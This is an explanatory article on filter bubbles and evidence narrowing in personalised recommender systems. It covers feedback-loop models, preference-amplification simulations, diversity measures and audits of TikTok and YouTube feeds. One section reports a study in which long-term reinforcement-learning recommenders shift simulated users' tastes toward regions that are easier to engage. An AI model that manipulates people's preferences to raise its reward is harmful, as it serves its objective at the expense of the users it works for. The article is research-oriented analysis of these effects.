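# Filter bubbles and evidence narrowing in adaptive personalisation

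## What a filter bubble is and what personalisation can leave out

A filter bubble forms when an algorithm that tailors content to each user narrows what that user sees. The American activist Eli Pariser made the term famous in a 2011 book, mostly with news and politics in mind. The same kind of tailoring can also shape a summary of product reviews or the answers of an AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations. A relevant complaint or warning in the source material may then never reach the person who asked, which may be worse than a dull feed. Evidence narrowing is this loss of relevant evidence through personalised selection.

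### How a personalised system chooses

Nearly all such systems have a pool of candidate items, a user profile and a scoring model. The candidates may be posts, films, reviews or single sentences from reviews. The profile is the system's stored estimate of what the user likes or cares about, and it may be a set of tags, a written note or a long row of numbers. The scoring model takes the profile and one candidate and returns a number for how well they fit, and the system shows the candidates with the highest numbers. Large platforms do this in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a page for software developers, lists candidate generation, which cuts a huge pool down to a manageable one, then scoring, then re-ranking, which adjusts the order for things like diversity and freshness.

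Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, outlines how Facebook personalises a user's feed. The system first gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and followed Pages, and a lightweight model keeps roughly 500 of them. Further models then predict what the user will do with each post, such as scroll past it or click a link and spend time on the outside website. These models use signals such as how long the user spent on status updates in the past 14 days, or how often they quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven. Each post gets a relevance score, and the feed shows posts in order of score, with some adjustment for balance. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes the same steps for Instagram's feed, with a first cut to about 700 posts.

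Re-ranking can only reorder the posts that the lightweight model kept, so no later rule for variety can restore a post that model dropped. The balance Meta describes is between formats, with the system avoiding several videos in a row. A feed could therefore alternate between video, photo and text and still stay on one subject.

The profile comes from feedback. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard division between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a direct statement of preference, such as a rating or an answer to a question about one's interests. Implicit feedback is any behaviour from which a system infers preferences, such as viewing, saving or forwarding a post. Explicit feedback takes effort, so only a small share of users give it, and those tend to be the more expressive ones. Implicit feedback is plentiful, but researchers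 have usually treated it as positive only. A click counts as a sign of interest, while the lack of a click is hard to interpret. Meta's scrolling signals suggest that large platforms no longer treat it this way. Clicks are also only a rough guide to taste. *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* (Dahlgren, 2021) gives the example of an atheist who visits a religious website to collect counterarguments.

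Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, and found that people deliberately click or skip things to steer the algorithm, a behaviour the standard division misses. The paper opens with Ariela, a design student whose feeds start out varied and become repetitive. She then skips videos she normally enjoys, hoping to get something different. She has noticed the feedback loop, in which what the system shows her affects how she responds, and her response affects what it shows next.

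### One term, several worries

The idea of personalised news is older than the worry about filter bubbles. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to software that would read every newswire and newspaper and write a personal summary, a newspaper "printed in an edition of one", which he called the Daily Me. He thought people would want a Daily Us instead on Sunday afternoons, when they like to come across things they never knew interested them. He proposed a knob on the screen, like a volume control, for turning personalisation up or down. Elon University preserves passages describing both newspapers in its database of early predictions.

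By 2011 personalised filters were in use and, in Pariser's account, users had been given no way to adjust them. His book starts with two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) recounts that one friend's first page of results had links about the spill, while the other's had nothing about it except a BP advertisement. Two searches are weak evidence, and by Bruns's account later audits found that different users' results mostly overlap. Pariser drew on such cases to describe "a unique universe of information for each of us", which grows as clicks on a topic bring more articles on it and those articles bring more clicks.

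It is less clear what is wrong with living in such a universe, because the book gives several answers. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) collects some of them. Users hear their own ideas back, which Pariser calls "invisible autopropaganda". They have fewer of the chance encounters that lead to insight. Their confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever fits existing beliefs, gets stronger. And stories about sex, power and gossip get through most easily, because people click on them. These worries do not fit together well, since a feed full of celebrity gossip, for example, does not confirm anyone's political beliefs.

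In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview with The Marginalian, Pariser also said that Netflix would rather show a film that the viewer will rate four out of five than one with an even chance of a five or a one. The safer film has the higher expected rating, four rather than three, but a viewer who is shown only safe films will miss the risky ones they would have rated five.

Bruns complains that Pariser never properly defined his term, so researchers had to bring their own definitions, which can differ widely. In Bruns's own definition, a filter bubble emerges when a group of people prefer to communicate with one another and exclude outsiders, with no algorithm involved. Dahlgren objects more to the reasoning. He considers the claim that personalisation gives people different information strong but nearly trivial, and he finds the leap from there to the claim that it polarises a whole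 society unsubstantiated.

### Filter bubble, echo chamber, selective exposure

One way to distinguish filter bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure is by what narrows the information people see. In a filter bubble, a personalising algorithm does it. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, and it needs no algorithm. In *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016) describe the "pillarised" Netherlands of the last century, where by common account Catholics read a Catholic newspaper, joined a Catholic sports club and listened to Catholic radio. Selective exposure is people's own tendency to choose information that agrees with them. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues call this self-selected personalisation, and distinguish it from the pre-selected kind that a website carries out, often without the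 user's knowledge. The two can overlap, as when someone opens Facebook because they want an algorithm to select what they see.

People modestly prefer information that supports their views over information that challenges them, a tendency called selective exposure. Dahlgren cites a meta-analysis in which the average preference was d = 0.36, about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.46 for political information. The evidence that people actively avoid challenging material is much weaker. In one study he quotes, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to look at the *New York Times* website in the same month.

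On a real feed, several causes can combine to keep a Facebook user from seeing conservative news. Her friends may not post any, so it is missing from the pool of posts. The ranking may put it at position 300. Or it may appear near the top and she scrolls past it, which may lower the score of the next such post. Facebook also offers a chronological feed of followed accounts, and comparing it with the ranked feed would give some idea of how much the ranking contributes, at least for that day.

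Researchers often do not try to separate these causes. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, use "echo chamber" to cover the filter bubble as well. Of the 129 studies they reviewed, 76 supported the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support. Much of the difference in results is linked to method. Studies that map who connects with whom on a platform often find like-minded clusters, while surveys and other research on people's whole media diet tend not to. Like-minded users could cluster even with the ranking switched off, so the 76-to-26 split does not measure support for filter bubbles.

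### Three meanings in forty studies

Albert and colleagues developed a classification scheme for what researchers measure when they write "filter bubble". They searched four databases for work from 2011 to the end of 2024 that combined the term with personalisation, and found 961 papers, or 626 without duplicates. Screening for peer-reviewed empirical work on recommender systems left 313, and a check of the full texts left 116. They coded 40 of these in four rounds of ten. The first round was a random sample. The second covered papers on mitigation, the third covered papers from outside computer science, because that field had dominated so far, and the fourth covered papers that model context, where the scheme still had gaps. They stopped when new papers no longer added concepts, then tested the scheme on seven papers from after 2024 and did not need to change it. This kind of sampling is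 good for finding the range of meanings, but it can't be used to estimate how common each one is.

They found three recurring meanings:

- **Algorithmic exposure bubble.** The narrowing sits in the system's output. One study in the sample compared two news websites with different recommenders, and measured the topics and political diversity of what they recommended.
- **User-behaviour-narrowing bubble.** The narrowing sits in what users do with the recommendations: what they click on, consume or come back to.
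- **Preference-reinforcement bubble.** Here the user's wants or opinions harden or shift. All the studies of this kind in the sample model repeated exchanges between user and system, which makes sense, since reinforcement takes time.

Results about exposure, behaviour and opinion can point in opposite directions and all be right. A news site may recommend articles on ten subjects to a reader who only opens the football, so exposure is broad but behaviour is narrow. Or a feed may show someone one side's politics for a year without changing their opinions. Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What are Filter Bubbles Really?*, blamed the vague original thesis for the contrasting results and proposed a testable definition that covers only the technological filter bubble. Albert and colleagues also point out that two studies may both find reinforced preferences but attribute them to different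 causes, one to the algorithm and the other to the users, and that "selective exposure" or "echo chamber" is the better name when users are the cause.

For evidence narrowing, the chain has to start one step earlier, with the evidence that exists. A child's car seat might have 2,000 reviews, 20 of which report that the buckle jams. A summary personalised for a parent who always asks about price and looks may include none of those reports. If it does include one, the parent may not read it, or may read it and not believe it. Personalisation directly affects only the step from what exists to what the system shows. Exposure diversity, the variety of items a system shows a user, also belongs to that step. It doesn't measure what the user read or now thinks, and finding out what the system left out requires going back to the 2,000 reviews.

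A warning can also be missing by chance. Ten reviews drawn at random from the 2,000 will include none of the 20 buckle reports about nine times in ten. The profile accounts only for any increase above that rate.

### Putting a number on variety

A common measure of variety is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Sort the items into categories, write p for the share of items in each category, and add up over all categories:

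H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a feed has eight posts, two each on politics, sport, science and music. Each topic has a quarter of the posts, so H is 2 bits. With five posts on sport and one on each of the other topics, H falls to about 1.55 bits. If all eight are on sport, H is zero.

The number depends on how one draws the categories (eight posts on eight different sports also score zero if "sport" is a single category). It does not depend on which category is which. Suppose the other 1,980 reviews of the car seat split evenly between price, looks and comfort. The entropy of the whole set is then 1.65 bits. Removing all 660 reviews about looks lowers it to 1.10, while removing the 20 about the buckle lowers it only to 1.58. By this measure, a summary that leaves out the jamming buckle is nearly as varied as the original, and much more varied than one that leaves out looks.

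### What can go missing

In a May 2011 *New York Times* article, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser called it "fairly harmless" when filters sort information about consumer products. The buckle suggests otherwise, and a selection based on a user's interests can easily leave out other sorts of evidence too.

Negative evidence counts against the thing being judged, such as hotel guests' reports that the walls are thin. Safety-related evidence concerns possible harm, as with the buckle. Minority evidence comes from a small share of the sources and may well be favourable, as when the one left-handed reviewer of a pair of scissors reports that they work fine. Dissenting evidence disagrees with the prevailing view or with the user's own, such as a letter in the local paper against a bypass that the other correspondents want. Dissent need not be rare, because if a town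 splits evenly over the bypass, each side's view is dissent to the other, and a feed could hide dissent from both. The kinds also overlap, as the buckle reports are negative and safety-related and come from one reviewer in a hundred.

Losing a film genre is different from losing a report that a child seat's buckle jams. If a streaming service stops offering someone westerns, other films take their place, and a viewer who misses westerns can search for them, which also corrects the profile. A liking for westerns is also a matter of taste, which is what a profile estimates. Whether a buckle jams has nothing to do with taste, so the report matters just as much to a parent who has only ever asked about colours, and no number of reviews about price can replace it. She needs to see the report only once, but if she never does, she has no reason to search for it. She may then give the seat five stars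 in the first week, which the system counts as a sign that its selection was good.

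## How feedback narrows a user profile

In the feedback loop, the system estimates what the user likes, selects items that fit the estimate, observes what the user does with them, and updates the estimate. A new user who clicks on two football posts sees more football posts next time and clicks on more of them, partly because there are more to click on. The system then raises its estimate of her interest in football again, though her actual interest may not have changed.

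The data a recommender system collects in each round depends on what it showed users in every earlier round. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) compares two toy film recommenders. One recommends films from its running estimates, wrongly estimates that two users have the same preferences, and so recommends them the same films. The other picks films at random, and its recommendations do not converge in this way.

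### Missing clicks

A user cannot click on an item the system never shows her. Her not clicking on it is no evidence about her taste, but a profile that only counts clicks gives that item the same zero as one she saw and ignored a hundred times.

Dividing clicks by showings helps, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a user would click on 60% of science posts and 50% of sport posts. The system shows her one post of each, then keeps showing whichever topic has the higher click rate so far. If she skips the science post and clicks on the sport post, science has a rate of zero. The rate for sport will fall as she skips some sport posts, but it can't reach zero because it already includes a click, so the system never shows her science again. The probability of this start is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so at least one in five such users will end up seeing only sport although they prefer science. This is lock-in,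 a state in which early selections keep a system from learning that the user needs something else. Collecting more data in this way won't help because all of it will be about sport.

### Two topics over twenty rounds

Narrowing can also happen without any bad luck. Suppose a feed starts with half its posts on each topic, the click rates are again 0.6 and 0.5, and each topic's share of the next round is proportional to its clicks in the last one. Out of 100 posts, science gets 30 clicks and sport gets 25, so science takes 30/55 of the next round, or 54.5%. Writing s for the share of science:

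next s = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

The odds of science against sport, s / (1 − s), grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 every round. After 10 rounds they are about 6 to 1, which gives science 86% of the feed. After 20 rounds they are about 38 to 1, or 97% of the feed, even though the user likes science only slightly more than sport. Entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.58 after 10 rounds and 0.17 after 20.

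The number of clicks depends on the number of posts shown as well as on taste, so the system treats its own last selection as evidence about the user. If the shares followed clicks per post instead, science would get 54.5% in every round. A longer memory would make the profile narrow much more slowly. With shares proportional to all clicks since the start, science would reach only 63% after 10 rounds and 66% after 20. A reset would put both topics back at half, and the odds in favour of science would start to grow again.

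The model assumes fixed click rates, so it leaves out boredom, which could stop the narrowing. If the click rate for science fell to 0.5 once science filled 70% of the feed, the odds would stay at that level. The model also leaves out new topics, and friends or search engines that might bring in sport from elsewhere. It uses average clicks and ignores chance. With equal click rates, the averages would never change, but in a feed with few posts, luck alone could eventually remove a topic, which would never return under this rule.

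### When the system misreads stable tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a larger community of 100 users, in which the value of each item to each user also stays fixed. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean that a platform learns from users' behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. Each user chooses one item per round, and ten new items arrive each round. Users can judge most of an item's value before choosing it, but they also favour items near the top of the list.

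Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. Four used popularity, item attributes, social connections or matrix factorisation, a method that learns a short row of numbers for each user and item from past choices. The other two were a random recommender and an ideal one that was given the true values. In one version, the systems trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they retrained every round for 90 rounds. The researchers then paired each user with the most similar user, as measured by the system, and calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both chose divided by the number that either chose.

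When the systems were trained once, paired users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, then drifted back. With repeated training, every system except the random one made them more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the effect grew over time without making users better off. The users who lost the most value tended to be those who had become most like their partners.

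This is an odd kind of filter bubble because users become more alike instead of drifting apart as Pariser described. Someone with unusual tastes still loses out, because she gets more of what her neighbours like in place of some of what she likes. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a similar pattern from a simulation in which women were the smaller group of users. The feedback loop amplified existing bias more for women than for men and also shifted the profiles the system held.

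The problem may be fairly simple to fix when tastes are stable. Chaney and colleagues ran a preliminary test of weighting, which corrects for the system's influence on the data, for example by counting a click more heavily when the system rarely showed that kind of item. In the test, weighting made users both better off and less alike.

A feedback loop can also make extreme content rarer. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulates a recommender that suggests items that similar users consumed, and users who choose among them by their own preferences. Most users pass over extreme items because they find little value in them, so the recommender shows fewer of them. The same process could also remove a niche item that a few people need.

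### When exposure changes tastes

So far we have assumed that the user's tastes don't change. But seeing a lot of something may also make people like it more, or dislike it, so even a perfectly accurate profile can narrow. Showing the science reader an even mix of posts for a week could help tell whether her profile is wrong or her taste has changed. If she clicks on half the sport posts, as she used to, her profile was wrong. If she clicks on only a fifth, her taste has probably changed.

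Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such changes run to extremes. They describe a user's interest in item a at time t by a number μₜ(a), positive for liking and negative for dislike. Interests are degenerate if they move without limit from where they began. Under weak degeneracy they get arbitrarily far away again and again, but may come back in between. Under strong degeneracy they don't come back:

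weak: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞  strong: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

Both must hold with probability 1. For an item that the system keeps showing forever, weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below it, plus a technical continuity condition. An interest that wanders at random meets these conditions, so weak degeneracy is little evidence of a problem. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size, and an average push outwards that stays above some minimum once interest is very high or very low.

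The simplest version of their model shows when the process stops by itself:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k is positive, each showing strengthens the interest in proportion to its current size, so the interest grows exponentially. If k lies between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item. Interest in a song that people enjoy less with each hearing might behave this way. More generally, interest settles if the update is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different starting levels closer together. A system can also avoid degeneracy by showing each item only a limited number of times, but then it needs a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time.

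Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user whose interests drift to extremes, with 100 items, five on screen at a time, over 5,000 steps. A system that always picked the items whose appeal changed fastest pushed her interests to extremes most quickly, followed by one given her exact current interests. Random selection was the slowest, but it too pushed her interests towards extremes. Switching personalisation off would only slow the drift for a user like this, so it matters whether such users exist.

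In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their own model uses matrix factorisation, which represents each user by a vector u and each item by a vector x. The item's score for that user is s = u·x, and the predicted probability that the user will like it is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The system shows items with probability proportional to e^(βs), so when β is high, it nearly always shows the highest-scoring items.

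Kalimeris and colleagues' key assumption is drift, meaning that the user's real chance of liking an item is always slightly more extreme than the prediction, higher if the score is positive and lower if it is negative. If the system predicts 70%, the truth might be 72%, and once the system has caught up, the truth might be 74%. The gap shrinks for items on which the user already has a firm opinion, but it never closes. Under this assumption, they prove that u gets longer with every expected update, as long as the items vary in every direction the vectors can describe. The only exception is when u is zero and the system predicts 50% for everything. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score moves further from zero.

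The proof rests on a similar assumption. Without drift, the predictions would match the user's real preferences and the expected updates would be zero. The proof shows how a small drift can build up in a realistic type of system, but it does not establish how large the drift is in real people.

In the simulations, a higher β concentrated recommendations faster on items the system had initially expected the user to like. Users who were interested in a type of problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Making the system update its estimate more slowly over time weakened the effect.

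They also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, with 37,000 users in each group. Videos with borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of what these users saw over a week. For the treated group, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer of them than the control group did, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So the heavily personalised feed did not maximise engagement. But the experiment doesn't show that the feed had changed anyone's taste, because users might have been tired of those videos all along.

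### Incentives to change what users like

In these models, changes in taste are a side effect, but they could also help a system meet its objective. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares myopic recommenders, which aim for immediate engagement, with recommenders that aim for engagement over a long period. The long-term recommenders train by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximises total reward. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, such a system gets more engagement by moving users towards them, even if its designers didn't intend this.

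Carroll and colleagues compared a long-term system with a myopic one on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. All the users start near 130 degrees. In two other regions of the circle, people choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The long-term system scored 7.49 for engagement against 5.71 for the myopic one, and it pushed tastes strongly towards one region. When the same choices were valued by the tastes users had at the start, the myopic system scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, so the long-term system's users were very engaged with things that would have been worth almost nothing to them before.

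The paper then changed the long-term system's goal so that it also got credit for choices that suited the user's original tastes or the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls natural shifts. Measured against the original tastes, the system's score rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell to 5.28. The paper describes this drop as slight, but it is about 30% and leaves engagement below the myopic system's, so a company that depends on engagement may not adopt the new goal.

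Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that this may not be true in real settings. Their method also penalises some harmless changes. For example, someone might slowly learn to enjoy opera because a music service keeps suggesting it. Her taste would have changed a lot, but she may be glad of it.

Users can resist as well. Ariela, the design student, skipped videos to change her feed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who click less in order to protect their opinions. An opinion x lies between −1 and 1. After a click on a recommendation u, and leaving friends aside, it becomes

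x(new) = αx(initial) + βx(old) + (1 − α − β)u

If a user doesn't click, her new opinion depends only on her initial opinion and her previous one. For a reactive user, the probability of clicking is divided by a fixed number κ whenever her opinion is at least δ away from her initial opinion.

Suppose α and β are both 0.3, a user's initial opinion is 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. One click moves her opinion to 0.4, and a second moves it to 0.52. If she always clicks, it settles at about 0.57. If δ is 0.5 and κ is 2, a reactive user halves her probability of clicking when her opinion reaches 0.52, and it falls to 0.26 after a round without a click. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would move her opinion past δ, her probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run. Her opinion then returns to its initial value, unless friends who still click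 pull it towards the recommended content.

She also loses everything she might have gained from the content. In the example, with each click worth 1, always clicking is better in the long run once she gives content more than about 36% of the weight and her original opinion the rest. In the main proofs, the platform recommends the same thing whatever she does, so the model doesn't cover Ariela's hope that skipping will change the feed. The model also rests on the assumption that the original opinion deserves protection. If she began with a mistaken belief and the articles were right, clicking less would preserve the mistake.

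### The diversity paradox

Some studies find that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but make total consumption less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. For example, if a shop recommends the same lamp to all its customers, each of them may buy something new, but total sales concentrate on the lamp.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, suspected that the result depends on whether one compares users with each other or follows them over time. Their simulation starts from real records of Amazon purchases by American volunteers from 2018 to 2020 and of plays on the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. They kept only people who were active for at least three months of each year, which left 1,021 shoppers with 1,448 items, and 366 listeners with 9,254 artists.

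Barlacchi and colleagues set up eight recommenders on the first six months of data and ran each for 24 simulated months. Each day, simulated users made as many choices as the real people had made. A user picked from the system's list of 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the user chose independently from a set that was 40% generally popular items, 40% items the user had often chosen before and 20% unfamiliar ones. At the end of each month, the recommender retrained on the simulated choices. The researchers tried adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs for each combination.

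A Gini coefficient for each person's choices measured individual diversity. It is 0 if a person chose all her items equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all her choices went to a few of them. A second Gini coefficient for total consumption measured collective diversity, and the average Jaccard index measured how similar users were.

| | Higher adoption rate, after 24 months | Passing months, at a fixed adoption rate |
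|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Amazon: small changes, mostly upwards at high rates. Last.fm: clearly higher | Falls on both |
| Collective diversity | Amazon: lower. Last.fm: little change, often lowest at middle rates | Falls on both, more and more slowly |
| Similarity between users | Amazon: more than doubles for three recommenders. Last.fm: rises by 15% at most | Amazon: rises. Last.fm: falls very slightly |

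The effects depended heavily on the recommender. On Amazon, the SpectralCF recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, grew by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already chose, instead shifted some purchases to niche items. On Last.fm, the individual gains under SpectralCF came mostly from listeners spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

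The paper concludes that the gain in individual diversity is illusory. Heavy users of recommendations start with more varied consumption, but consumption narrows along a similar path whatever the adoption rate. This partly explains the paradox, because a comparison after 24 months can show more variety among heavy users even while everyone's variety is falling.

It is less clear that recommenders cause the fall. The paper reports falling diversity at every adoption rate, including zero, at which nobody takes a recommendation. Simulated users' choices may narrow without recommendations, because 40% of the options they consider on their own come from their past favourites. Some of the decline may also come from the measure itself, if each month's figure covers a user's whole history so far, as the paper's definition suggests. For example, a shopper who buys coffee and one new item every month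 would have a Gini coefficient of 0 after one month and 0.42 after a year, although her habits hadn't changed.

### Exploration and what it costs

A system that shows only the items with the highest estimated appeal is exploiting its existing data. To collect data about other items, it has to explore by showing some whose appeal is uncertain. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an item at random a small share of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate.

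If the system in the two-topic example splits 10% of the posts evenly between science and sport and divides the rest by last round's clicks, science makes up 73% of the feed after 10 rounds, compared with 86% without the even split, and levels off at about 77%. The evenly split posts keep bringing in sport clicks, which also increase sport's share of the other 90%. In the long run the feed gets about 57.7 clicks per 100 posts, a little under 4% fewer than the 60 a science-only feed would get.

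More refined methods focus exploration on the items with the least data. An upper confidence bound algorithm adds a bonus to the estimate for items it has rarely shown. Thompson sampling draws a random value from the range of plausible click rates for each item and shows the items with the highest values. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, both methods slowed the drift to extremes compared with a system that had exact information about the user's interests. The drift was slower with the upper confidence bound algorithm than with Thompson sampling because it had to try every new item first. When the pool of items kept growing, the upper confidence bound algorithm could stop the drift at a lower growth rate than Thompson sampling needed.

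Exploration can backfire when exposure changes tastes. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the system that had exact information about the user's interests, and a little noise made the drift faster. The system sometimes showed an item whose appeal grew quickly, and then kept showing it. Adding more noise slowed the drift again.

In *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, Wang, Huang and Sang (2025) tested exploration in news recommendation. They ran seven recommenders through several rounds of simulated clicks, using click data from Microsoft News and the Norwegian newspaper *Adresseavisen*. For most of the recommenders, the top 20 articles covered fewer and fewer topics. DKN, which also uses a database of facts about the people and things in the news, narrowed less. LSTUR, which separates long-term from short-term interests, kept its variety on the Microsoft data but not on the Norwegian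 data, which span only a week.

Adding epsilon-greedy exploration to one of the models raised topic entropy by 11% on the Microsoft data and 3% on the Norwegian data, while the accuracy measures changed by about 2%. The average number of topics barely changed, from 5.05 to 5.04 on the Microsoft data, so exploration spread the articles more evenly over about the same number of topics.

Random picks are a slow way to find something as rare as the reports of the jamming buckle. If one turns up and the parent scrolls past it, the system may well count that as a lack of interest in buckles.

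## How narrow real feeds and search results are

Outside researchers can rarely read a platform's ranking code or rerun it for a different user, so they estimate how narrow a feed is from the posts that appear in it. The results of these studies, called audits, depend a lot on whose feed the researchers look at.

### How to audit a feed

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that pose as users, to study YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. The bots started with no viewing history, opened a random news video, let autoplay pick the next four, and collected about 20 sidebar recommendations at a time. This method captures what YouTube shows new users, but it can't reveal much about filter bubbles because the system has almost no profile to work with.

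To study personalisation with bots, researchers first have to make each bot show a preference, and the platform may not respond to it. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many election videos from one political side, but TikTok did not personalise their feeds politically to any meaningful degree. If the researchers had stopped there, they might have reported that TikTok has no filter bubble.

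Donated data come from real people, who install a browser extension that records their feed or hand over their history. Researchers don't have to guess how users behave, but volunteers may be unusual, and each feed already reflects years of following and clicking. If a socialist's feed is full of socialist posts, we can't tell from the recording alone whether they are there because of the user's choices or the platform's algorithm.

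A platform's own logs avoid the problem of relying on volunteers. The platform can also randomly assign users to different feeds, which is the cleanest way to find out what its algorithm does. But such experiments are rare and happen at the platform's discretion, as Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*.

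Counterfactual bots start from a real person's viewing history. For example, a woman might watch 200 videos, with 60 of the second hundred coming from partisan channels. A bot watches the same first hundred, then follows only recommendations. If 35 of its next hundred videos are partisan, her own searches, subscriptions and choices account for the other 25 she watched. If 75 are partisan, the recommendations alone would have led her to more partisan videos than she actually watched. The method is limited because the bot never rejects a recommendation, so its later recommendations are based on different feedback from hers, and because it can't copy what she did on other websites.

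With any of these methods, one early click can affect everything an account sees afterwards, so thousands of videos from a few accounts don't make a large sample. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) criticises an earlier audit for comparing 318 videos as if they were independent.

### Trained accounts on TikTok

TikTok's For You feed depends very little on whom a user follows, so it is useful for studying the algorithm's own contribution. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks before the election, with locations in New York, Texas and Georgia. Democratic and Republican accounts first spent a day watching up to 400 videos from one side, while neutral accounts skipped this step. All the accounts then spent six days watching whatever the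 For You feed offered. According to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, an account of the project, only 323 of the 567 attempts produced usable data because some phones lost their connection and TikTok flagged some accounts as bots. The successful runs yielded 284,093 recommendations, about a quarter of which had transcripts that the researchers could classify.

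TikTok showed both kinds of partisan account more material from their own side than it showed the neutral accounts. Since the bots made no choices during the six days, the difference must come from TikTok's response to the first day's viewing. Political content on the partisan accounts jumped right after that day and then declined, but it stayed above the level on the neutral accounts. The decline may be partly because the bots watched everything, which gives the system little to learn from.

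The narrowing was also uneven. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of this second gap consisted of attacks. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the videos on Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those on Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both. Attacks still count as exposure to the other side, so by that measure the Democratic accounts were less enclosed. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of the skew that likes, comments and follower counts would predict, and none accounted for all of it. They can't tell whether the rest came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

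In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave 68 accounts lasting interests, because real users choose what to watch as they scroll. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. The first 32 accounts were interested in cooking and one side of a contested topic, and videos on these interests soon filled about 70% of their feeds. Earlier work cited in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* had put the share for known interests at 30–50%. Some of the difference may be due to the accounts giving three strong signals for every matching video.

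Nearly all of that 70% was cooking. Another 32 accounts started with only the contested topic and accepted cooking videos if they came up later. Over 15 days, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 political videos in total. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos about the flat-earth theory, and the eight climate change accounts received six about climate change.

Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok treats topics prone to misinformation differently, since hashtag popularity does not explain the pattern. The bots' rule for accepting videos may also have contributed, because they accepted every cooking video but only those climate videos that took their side. If half of the climate videos did, cooking would have had twice the acceptance rate. Starting from even odds in the earlier two-topic feed model, the odds in favour of cooking would then double every round and reach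 32 to 1 after five rounds. But the political accounts followed the same rule and their feeds stayed political, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

Accounts that liked one side of US politics mostly saw that side, with occasional videos from the other. Four more accounts liked both sides equally, but their feeds still leaned left. The left-leaning share of those feeds rose from about 85% to 90% (from −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 is entirely left-leaning and 1 is entirely right-leaning). Pecher and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²² for this preference, but it must come from counting many observations per account, since there were only four accounts.

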